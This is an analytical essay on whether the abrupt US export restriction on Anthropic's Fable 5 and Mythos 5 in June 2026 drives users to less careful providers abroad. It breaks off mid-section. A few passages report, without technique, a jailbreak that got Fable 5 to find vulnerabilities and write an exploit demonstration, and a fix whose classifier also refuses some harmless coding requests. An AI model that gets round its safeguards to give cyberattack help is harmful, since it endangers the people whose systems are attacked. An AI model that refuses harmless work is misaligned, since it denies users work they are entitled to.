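# Does unpredictable regulation of AI models push users to less safe providers abroad?

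## What the claim says and what must be true for it to hold

Companies all over the world rent their most capable AI models from a few American developers, and since June 2026 they have known that the US government can cut off access. On 11 June, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services company, announced a partnership with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. TCS planned to train 50,000 employees on Claude. The next day, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to every foreign national. Anthropic had no practical way to sort its users by citizenship, so it switched both models off for everybody, including TCS.

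TCS came out of this fairly well. Analysts who spoke to Business Today (2026) expected no immediate disruption, because most such partnerships were still training staff and running pilots. Anthropic's older models kept working, and TCS also has agreements with OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Fable 5 had been on public sale for three days, too short a time to build much on it. Some users still felt the loss. In Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, Haitham Mengad, co-founder of the AI music start-up Stems Labs, called the episode "a powerful moment" for seeing open-source models as an alternative.

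The claim is that when a government restricts an AI model without warning or published criteria, users, especially those abroad, conclude that they cannot rely on that country's providers and switch to providers elsewhere. If the new providers take less care over safety, the restriction would weaken the safety standards it should have supported.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, made a good part of this argument within days. He told Gordon (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that until Washington clarifies its criteria for approving models, companies and governments "will definitely be exploring options" from outside the United States. He named Mistral, Cohere and Chinese open-source models. But exploring these options is very different from adopting them, and the providers he named differ considerably from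 one another.

The claim describes a form of regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity to a jurisdiction with looser rules to escape stricter ones. In safety arbitrage, users end up with a provider that takes less care over safety, whether or not they sought that. Leakage is the share of a restricted activity that continues elsewhere instead of stopping.

Leakage and safety arbitrage need separate names because they can differ widely in size. Suppose a restriction cuts off 100 firms, of which 40 give up the work and 60 carry on with another provider. Leakage is then 60%. If 50 of those 60 choose a provider as careful as the old one, only the other 10 count as safety arbitrage. Reporting all 60 as a loss for safety would overstate the loss sixfold.

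Regulatory arbitrage usually brings to mind a company that relocates, and AI developers do weigh regulation when they decide where to build. *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'* (Birchall, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused plans for a data centre in the UK, citing regulatory uncertainty and high energy costs. The claim about unpredictable restrictions instead concerns adopters, the people, firms and governments that build their work on a provider's model and can change provider without moving. The American order bound Anthropic, not TCS, so if TCS dropped Claude for Mistral, it would be looking for a supplier that Washington cannot cut off rather than escaping a strict rule. It might not consider how careful that supplier is about safety.

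### Why Washington can reach a customer in Mumbai

Most of the best-known models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves) on servers it controls. Customers send requests over the internet, often through an application programming interface (API), and get answers back. API customers never hold the model, so the provider can withdraw it at any time.

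Open-weight models differ because the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, modify and run them on their own machines. A firm that downloaded GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released that same June, can keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government decides, but it has no guarantee of getting the next version.

Safeguards are measures that keep people from using a model for harm, such as refusals, automated filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of customer behavior. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes layered safeguards for Fable 5. The company tried to make jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its restrictions) either narrow or very hard to find, and it watched for those that succeeded. It also kept customer data for 30 days so that its staff could study the successful jailbreaks.

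Filters, monitoring and data retention depend on every request passing through the provider's servers. When an adopter runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, the developer sees none of these requests. The only safeguard left is the caution the developer trained into the weights, which the adopter can alter. Hürriyet Daily News notes, as a reassurance to users, that a Chinese developer cannot read their data in this arrangement, but nobody outside the adopter is watching for misuse either.

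An export control is a rule that restricts the transfer of goods, software or technical information to people in other countries, usually by requiring a licence. According to the law firm Steptoe, once the US government has put a product under export control, providing it to a foreign national abroad is an export that needs a federal licence. American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export", which is how the June order could cover Anthropic's own foreign employees.

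Hosted models fit this framework badly. Their weights never leave American territory, but access to their capability crosses the border, as Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Lawyers still dispute whether existing law clearly covers that access. Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, nonetheless advises clients to check internal tools and autonomous agents for embedded API calls, because a foreign employee who uses such a tool may unknowingly be receiving an export.

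Washington regulates the provider, which operates under American law and so stops serving the customer, over whom Washington gains no direct power. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026), written for British clients, notes that a domestic legal or political dispute in the United States is enough to cause this, even without hostility to the UK. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treats the order as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal.

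Governments mostly can't restrict open-weight models. Reddie notes that export restrictions have so far not covered them because no government can contain a model after publication. Restrictions on models therefore most affect API access, where a provider's safeguards work best, and this is much of the reason the claim is persuasive.

### The four links

For the claim to hold, four things must be true together:

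1. The restriction is unpredictable.
2. Adopters switch provider because it is unpredictable.
3. The providers they switch to take less care over safety.
4. Good safety standards therefore reach fewer people.

Each of these conditions is plausible, but they are separate, and people often present evidence for one as evidence for all of them. For example, a chart of rising Chinese model use gives little evidence about why people switched and none about whether they are now less safe.

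### Unpredictable is not the same as strict

Strictness is how much a rule forbids. Predictability is how far those affected can tell in advance what the rule forbids, when it will apply and how they can challenge it. A government could ban every model above a published level of capability, give a year's notice and let a court hear objections. That rule would be extremely strict but predictable. The United States in the spring of 2026 was closer to the reverse, lenient but unpredictable. Birchall describes its regulation as relatively light-touch, but a letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon.

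The remedy depends on whether adopters leave because rules are strict or because they cannot plan. A government can make its rules more predictable by fixing the procedure while keeping every safety requirement, but if strictness is driving adopters away, it has to choose between those requirements and its providers' customers. Anthropic, a party to the dispute, favors fixing the procedure. It accepts that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

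Six tests make predictability something one can check:

1. Notice. Do adopters learn of the restriction early enough to move critical work?
2. Stated reasons. Does the government explain what danger it found, so that others can tell whether their own model shares it?
3. Published criteria. Could a provider have read the rule beforehand and worked out whether its model would fall under it?
4. Equal treatment of similar products. Does the restriction also cover rival models with the same dangerous capability? If not, adopters are left guessing which company is out of favour.
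5. A route of appeal. Can someone affected take the decision to a body with the power to overturn it, and get an answer while it still matters?
6. A known duration. Does the restriction come with an end date, or with conditions for lifting it?

Uncertainty about how long a restriction will last is easy to underrate. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls and access began returning on 1 July. That was 19 days after the order, but on 12 June customers could not tell whether to plan for three weeks without access or three years.

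If a restriction passes most of these tests, the first link does not hold, and any customers it drives away are leaving because it is strict rather than unpredictable. A government can justify failing some of the tests. Advance notice that a dangerous model will be withdrawn gives attackers time to use it, so a government with real evidence of an imminent attack has good reason to skip the notice. It has much less excuse for not providing criteria, reasons and an appeal afterwards.

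### Whether adopters switch, and why

The second link contains two claims, that adopters switch and that unpredictability is the cause, and either can fail.

Many adopters may not switch providers. For the vast majority of work, the newest frontier model is not critical, Prashant Yadav of the consultancy Amrop India argues in HFS Research's *Anthropic pulling the plug will push Indian IT firms* (2026). Firms doing such work can go back to an older Claude model. Others will practise second-sourcing, which means keeping another supplier ready in case the main one fails. According to the same article, Indian IT firms are likely to add fallback models without abandoning the leading proprietary ones. Second-sourcing leaves most of the work with the original provider, at least for now, but makes it much easier to leave later.

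The claim also requires that adopters can get comparable products from suppliers outside the controlling country, which export control specialists call foreign availability. A commentary from the think tank CEPA argues that the United States habitually overestimates how unique its technology is. Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that there is no ready alternative. Warner has the better case for frontier cybersecurity work, but CEPA does for drafting emails and most office software.

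Users may also switch because of price. Gordon reports that a million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word) cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and $50 from Fable 5, about fourteen times as much. That gap gave firms a strong reason to switch on 11 June, before anyone had received a letter. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek to cut costs. If most movers are like Lindy, the second link fails even if American providers lose many customers. Birchall cites a survey by the cloud platform CUDO Compute in which 43% said that cost and performance outweigh concerns about sovereignty when they decide where to run AI.

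### Whether the new provider is less careful

A foreign provider is not necessarily less safe. An adopter that moves to Mistral goes to a provider covered by the European Union's AI rules, which are among the most comprehensive in the world. Adopters may also switch from one American developer to another. Gordon reports that Japan's response to the order included a suggestion that it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences.

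Some adopters will want a domestic supplier. The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* points to Sarvam, a Bengaluru company that has released two open-source models, neither close to Fable 5 in ability. A weaker model can do less damage, so it might leave the world no worse off even if its safeguards are lighter.

A model can be safe for the company using it or safe for everyone else. Mengad told Hürriyet Daily News that he saw no risk in Chinese models, and he may be right about the risk to his own company, whose data stays on its own machines if it runs the model there. The third link concerns the risk to everyone else, which depends on whether the model helps someone write malware and whether anyone would notice. The same locally run model can pose little risk to the company and a serious risk to others.

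### Whether safety standards reach fewer people

If adopters do move to less careful providers, the effect on safety depends on who they are. A firm that uses AI to summarise invoices gives up safeguards it would never have triggered, but a few hundred hackers making the same move could matter a great deal. The restriction may also keep a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it, so the net effect depends on how many users leave and what they switch to.

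Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, expects that if models as capable as Mythos are risky, "China will also not want them to be open". If Beijing acted on that concern, users who had left American providers for Chinese ones would face limits there too.

The longer-run version of the fourth link, which concerns influence, seems harder to dismiss. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, says that unilateral control may raise American leverage in the short term while encouraging allies to reduce their dependence on American AI. A country whose firms and ministries no longer use American models has less reason to follow American practice on testing or monitoring models. A count of customers lost in June would not capture this loss of influence, which could take years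 to appear.

### Where evidence can come from

The June order lasted under three weeks, too short to settle much, so most of the evidence has to come from usage data and from older or related cases. Past export controls, on goods as different as soybeans and satellites, help test the second link because they show how much trade shifted to foreign suppliers. The behaviour of cloud customers who lost trust in American providers also helps test it, especially whether people who say they will leave actually do. Data localization laws, which require firms to store or process data inside a country, are relevant to the third link because they can push adopters towards a local provider regardless of how careful it is. The American limits on encryption exports in the 1990s are relevant to the fourth because we can compare the security that officials hoped to protect with the security that buyers got.

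## How the United States withdrew two AI models in June 2026

The claim needs at least one restriction that really was unpredictable, and the June order is the obvious candidate.

### The earlier fight with the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Trump administration had been fighting since the winter. The Defense Department had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his staff to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to drop both limits, and the company refused.

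On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Within days Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. These facts are undisputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). So when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic alone in June, onlookers already had an explanation unrelated to safety.

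### A voluntary review

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer such a model for government review up to 30 days before they gave it to other trusted partners, and officials would help choose those partners.

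Trump's order also states that nothing in the review scheme authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. A clause near the end preserves any authority that other laws give to federal departments, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. A developer who read only the statement about licensing on 3 June could reasonably have concluded that releasing a model needed nobody's permission.

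### Three days on sale

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Government testers had spent weeks probing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company notified officials of the release date several times and heard no objection. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites another person close to the company as saying the government had approved the release. Both sources are on Anthropic's side of the dispute.

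On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials. Its researchers had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so officials had reason to take the warning seriously. At least five other companies also called, according to Axios.

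Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, which arrived that afternoon, included a warning of criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. users, including Americans, had lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time.

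### Two accounts of the cause

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's version on X the next day. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had broken through the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put keeping its product on sale ahead of safety. Sacks called the export control a reluctant step and wanted it lifted once the company had patched the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware (*Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*).

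Anthropic called the bypass narrow and its results minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested, including the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing Anthropic.

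Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which also gave Moussouris the report. It is still better than what the government has offered, since officials have published no technical evidence. But Anthropic's tests show only that what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5 was available elsewhere, while Sacks was worried about what else an attacker might get out with the same technique. Anthropic answers that the technique exposed none of Mythos's special abilities and that thousands of hours of testing had turned up no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

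Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, the department's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs export controls, told a House committee that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When pressed on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026).

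If Anthropic's tests are accurate, a foreign user who lost Fable 5 on 12 June could have got the same vulnerability findings from Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order did not cover.

### The letter and the law behind it

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter. These letters let the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a rule. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but Lutnick's covered every foreign national in the world.

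Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

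Section 744.22(b) is a rule about Chinese and Russian spies, so it does not obviously justify an order that cuts off a bank in Toronto. Commerce could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the stated risk some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using these grounds against everyone regardless of country.

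The more basic dispute is over whether anything was exported, since the weights of a hosted model stay on American servers. The deemed-export rule does not clearly apply, because it covers only a "release" of technology or source code, and a user sees neither the weights nor the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release.

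BIS had also taken the position, in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export so long as no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and Mayer Brown notes that they were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill is evidence that BIS lacked that power, although legislatures sometimes pass laws just to remove doubt.

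One of the two arguments available to the government relies on distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If distillation can extract a model's abilities, access starts to look like a transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review counters that the regulations exempt ordinary finished programs from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from one to its source code.

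Rozenshtein raises the other possibility, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify. That would avoid the problem of "release", since the user receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any type of answer or any controlled item that the answers would help to build. No court has decided the question, though Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least facially plausible, while *Harvard Law Review* calls it novel and uncertain.

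### How the order ended

Anthropic negotiated rather than sue. Its technical staff met officials almost every day, and on 26 June Lutnick partly relented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Anthropic describes those organisations as American. Fable 5, which ordinary customers had been using, remained restricted, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

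OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day, but only to a short list of partners. The administration had asked it to stagger the release while officials looked into security concerns, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). OpenAI complied but called the reviews unsustainable. Its customers were less affected than Anthropic's, because waiting for a new model is much easier than losing one already built into a product.

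Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier would also make Fable 5 refuse more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government that it would look for and fix security risks, work with officials on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The exact terms are not public. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

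### The order against the six tests

Customers got no notice, and Anthropic got a few hours, counting from the first calls that Friday. The government can defend this failure more easily than the others, since a warning would also have reached attackers.

Lutnick cited the danger of diversion to foreign military intelligence but did not describe the bypass or explain how spies would use it. As of 12 June, Anthropic had received only verbal evidence. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick with a dozen questions. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and whether other public models had the same capability, information that developers of rival models would also have wanted.

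The government had published no criteria. The NSA had not yet set its threshold for a covered frontier model, and it was going to be classified. An unnamed official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, but did not say how that level would be measured.

Other departments did not check Commerce's judgement either, although the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications. Kessler confirmed to the House committee that no interagency review had preceded the June letter, and said that the law required none for is-informed letters. The section of the 2018 act that Lutnick cited also sets out an interagency process with public notice for identifying emerging technologies, and the four members of Congress had already asked on what basis he had skipped it. Such a review would have been slower, but it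 would have given developers some warning of how officials were thinking.

*Equal treatment of similar products.* GPT-5.5 stayed on sale although, in Anthropic's tests, it could find the same vulnerabilities. The administration answered that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. This is coherent if officials were worried about everything Mythos could do and not only about Amazon's findings. Their treatment of GPT-5.6 two weeks later also suggests that they were not concerned with Anthropic alone. But the government only made a request of OpenAI, while it sent Anthropic a letter threatening prosecution. Hegseth also hurt the government's case by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

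*A route of appeal.* Anthropic could apply for licences, but these were of little use because it has hundreds of millions of users and does not know their nationality. Its customers had no part in the process, so one of them, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to strike down the order. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, before the court had ruled.

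Lutnick's licence requirement had no known duration, since it applied "until further notice". Sacks, a former official, named a patch for the jailbreak as the condition for ending it in a post on X, and that is roughly what happened. But his post did not bind Commerce, and on 26 June Lutnick was still keeping Fable 5 offline without saying what remained to be done.

The order failed completely on criteria and did badly on almost every other measure, so the first part of the claim, that regulation is unpredictable, holds for this case. Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route in Trump's executive order. That would make the system more predictable if following the route protected a developer. But Anthropic received the letter even though it had given the government early access to the model and worked with government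 testers for weeks.

### From July to December

Legion dropped its lawsuit once access returned. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) argues that the 30 June letter leaves the problem in place, because it sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and offers no hearing or appeal if Commerce does so. Two of Legion's lawyers wrote the paper, so it is not a neutral source, but the text of the letter supports it on this point. Dropping the suit also left the meaning of "export" for hosted models unchanged from 12 June.

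Two courts did rule on the Pentagon dispute, and they reached opposite results. Anthropic had to sue in both because Hegseth had relied on two separate statutes. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its only remaining claim specific to Anthropic was that officials could not trust the company.

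On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote in late November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The litigation doesn't directly affect customers abroad, but it shows how long a legal remedy can take. The San Francisco judgment came six months after the designation,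 while the model order lasted 18 days.

The review framework could have fixed much of what went wrong in June, since a published threshold would have told developers which models were at risk. The White House announced that it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The document was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the arrangement as de facto licensing. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Adopters in Paris or Delhi cannot plan around unpublished rules, even if the rules are reasonable.

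Relations between Anthropic and the administration have improved. When Lutnick was asked on 2 September whether he trusted Amodei, he replied, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). This is good news for Anthropic's customers, but it gives them a reason to watch the company's standing with one cabinet secretary, and they have no rule to consult. As far as is publicly known, Commerce has not sent another is-informed letter about an AI model since June. These letters are private, so a developer could be under one without its customers knowing.

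## How the risk of a cut-off changes what buyers choose

Anthropic's customers had regained access to its models by early July, but Lutnick had kept the right to cut them off again, and nobody outside his department could say how likely that was. A customer facing that risk can continue as before, continue but keep a backup supplier, or leave.

An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a firm in Toronto drafts contracts with an American model that is worth $1,200 a year more to it than the best non-American one, after allowing for price. Each year there is a 10% chance that the US government cuts off access for a few weeks, which would cost the firm $3,000 in missed deadlines and hurried rebuilding. Keeping a second supplier ready would cost $180 a year and reduce that loss to $500. For simplicity, assume the non-American provider never cuts anyone off.

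If the firm relies on the American model alone, it gains $1,200 and expects to lose $300 (10% of $3,000), so it comes out $900 ahead of the foreign model. If it also pays for the second supplier, it gains $1,200, spends $180 and expects to lose $50, which leaves it $970 ahead. It should therefore keep the American model and buy the backup.

The backup costs $180 a year and saves $2,500 in any year with a cut-off, so on average it saves money if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 7.2% (180/2,500).

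| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Gain from the American model alone | Gain with a second supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,050 | $995 |
| 7.2% | $984 | $984 |
| 10% | $900 | $970 |
| 40% | $0 | $820 |
| 100% | −$1,800 | $520 |

Without a backup, the firm should switch to the foreign model once the risk of a cut-off passes 40%. With a backup, it should keep the American model whatever the risk, because even if Washington cut it off every year, the backup and the remaining loss would cost $680, less than the $1,200 the American model is worth to it.

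The choice depends most on how much more the American model is worth to the buyer than the alternative, which was $1,200 a year for the first firm. Another firm, which uses AI to sort invoices, finds the American model worth only $200 a year more. At a 10% risk of a cut-off, that firm would be worse off than if it switched to the alternative, by an average of $100 a year if it relied on the American model alone and $30 a year if it added a backup, so it should switch. At that risk, so should every buyer who values the American model at less than $230 a year above the alternative.

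The buyers who leave out of caution are therefore those who only slightly preferred the American model, and a modest price cut by a foreign provider would have moved them too. Because DeepSeek charges so much less, there may be many such buyers. When one of them leaves after a scare, price and fear have both contributed, and the buyer may not know which mattered more.

Two of the assumptions make the backup look more reliable than it is. One is that a second American supplier would still be available. That would have been true in June, because the order covered only Anthropic, but a rule for every model above some level of capability could cut off both suppliers at once. A buyer who fears US government action in general, rather than action against Anthropic in particular, needs a backup outside the United States. The other assumption is that foreign providers are safe from their own governments,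 but Beijing could restrict a Chinese company's hosted service just as abruptly.

Predictable restrictions can keep customers that equally strict but unpredictable ones would drive away. Suppose Washington still cuts the Toronto firm off one year in ten, but always announces it a year ahead. The firm then needs the backup only in the year of the cut-off, so its average cost falls from $230 a year to $68, even if the warning doesn't make the cut-off itself any less costly. The invoice firm, which had left for good, can now use the American model nine years out of ten and the foreign one in the tenth, if switching costs little.

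### Why buyers are slow to leave and slow to return

Switching models is often expensive. A firm that builds on a model spends money writing and testing prompts, connecting its databases and training its staff, and it cannot get that money back if it switches. Economists call this a sunk cost.

*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models how sunk costs affect a firm's decision to enter a market when the price of its product moves up and down at random. Say production costs the firm $100 a month and the interest on its entry cost is another $10. If the price were certain to stay the same, the firm should enter at any price above $110. When the price is uncertain, it should hold out for more, because by waiting it may learn that the price is about to fall, and it can always enter later. Once it has entered, it should put up with a price somewhat below $100, even if leaving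 costs nothing, because the price may recover and the firm would have to pay the entry cost again to come back.

Between the two trigger prices, firms neither enter nor leave the market, so whether a firm is in the market depends on where it started as well as on current conditions. This is called hysteresis. Dixit found that the gap between the triggers is significant even when sunk costs are small.

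His firm faces uncertain prices and an AI adopter faces uncertain access, but the same reasoning applies fairly directly. Companies that have already built on Claude should be reluctant to leave after one bad month. Companies that have yet to build anything should be the most affected, since they can delay the project or start it on another model at no extra cost. Companies that do leave may not return when the government lifts the restriction, because they will have sunk costs elsewhere. So an order that lasts under three weeks can have effects for years, mostly on projects that would never start on an American model.

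*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, argues that stable and credible government policy may do more to encourage companies to invest than tax incentives do.

### A tariff that never came

The best evidence that uncertainty alone has an effect comes from trade between China and the United States. In *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, Handley and Limão (2017) studied a threat that the United States made every year and never carried out.

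From 1980, China had "most favoured nation" status in the United States, so its exporters paid the same low tariffs as most other countries' exporters. The status was temporary, and after the Tiananmen Square protests, Congress voted every year through the 1990s on whether to revoke it. The House voted to revoke it three times. In 2000, Chinese goods faced an average tariff of 4%, which would have jumped to 31% if China had lost the status. The status became permanent when China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001.

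American tariffs on Chinese goods hardly changed at that point, so the rules were about as strict as before, but exports rose sharply. Handley and Limão wanted to know how much of that increase came from the end of the uncertainty and how much came from the many other changes under way in China.

Handley and Limão compared products, because losing the status would have raised the tariff enormously on some goods and hardly at all on others. If uncertainty had been holding exporters back, exports of the most threatened goods should have grown fastest once it ended, and between 2000 and 2005 they did. The pattern held when they allowed for actual tariffs, transport costs and different growth trends across sectors. It also held when they allowed for changes in American demand, using US imports from other countries, and changes in Chinese supply, using China's exports to other countries.

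Handley and Limão's model attributes a rise in exports of 32 log points, or about 38%, to the end of the tariff threat. That is roughly a third of the export growth in those years. An earlier draft, *Policy Uncertainty, Trade and Welfare* (2013), attributed 22–30% of Chinese exports to the United States after China joined the WTO to the end of the threat, so "a third" is only a rough estimate. Handley and Limão also estimate that the uncertainty had hurt American consumers as much as a permanent extra tariff of 13 percentage points.

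Ending the threat of a 31% tariff made policy more predictable, but it also lowered the average tariff exporters expected, so its effects could reflect less strict policy. To separate the two, Handley and Limão asked what would have happened if the range of possible tariffs had narrowed while the average stayed the same. They found that this alone accounts for a large fraction of the changes in trade and prices. The rest came from locking tariffs in below the old average.

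They found the effect only in industries where exporters face sunk costs, which fits Dixit's theory. They identified these industries by checking whether firms that export in one year tend to keep exporting in the next. An AI adopter that can swap one model for another in an afternoon has little to lose from a cut-off and little reason to act before one comes. Uncertainty should matter most where changing the model means repeating months of testing, as in a hospital system or a bank's fraud checks.

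Chinese exporters knew how high the threatened tariff was and roughly when Congress would vote, whereas Anthropic's customers knew much less on 12 June. On the other hand, the exporters lived under their threat for more than a decade, while adopters of AI models have lived through one episode. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the one-third figure to Claude. But in both cases, a threat can change behaviour on a large scale even if nobody ever carries it out.

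### Why governments go further than firms

Governments also decide how far to depend on a foreign supplier, and they can reach a very different decision from the Toronto firm's. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this choice mathematically. The paper is part of the research on what the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call weaponized interdependence, in which governments use the networks that connect economies to coerce those who depend on them.

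Their main example is payment systems, which get more useful as more people join. One dominant country runs a global system, and every other country also has a system of its own that works less well. Events happen in three steps:

1. Each government sets taxes and subsidies that push its banks towards the global system or the home one.
2. The dominant country makes each foreign bank an offer: do what we ask, or lose access.
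3. Banks accept or refuse, and business goes on.

A bank will accept any demand that costs it less than losing access would. The dominant country can therefore extract at most the difference between what the bank earns with access and what it would earn without it, and in the basic model the country extracts the full amount.

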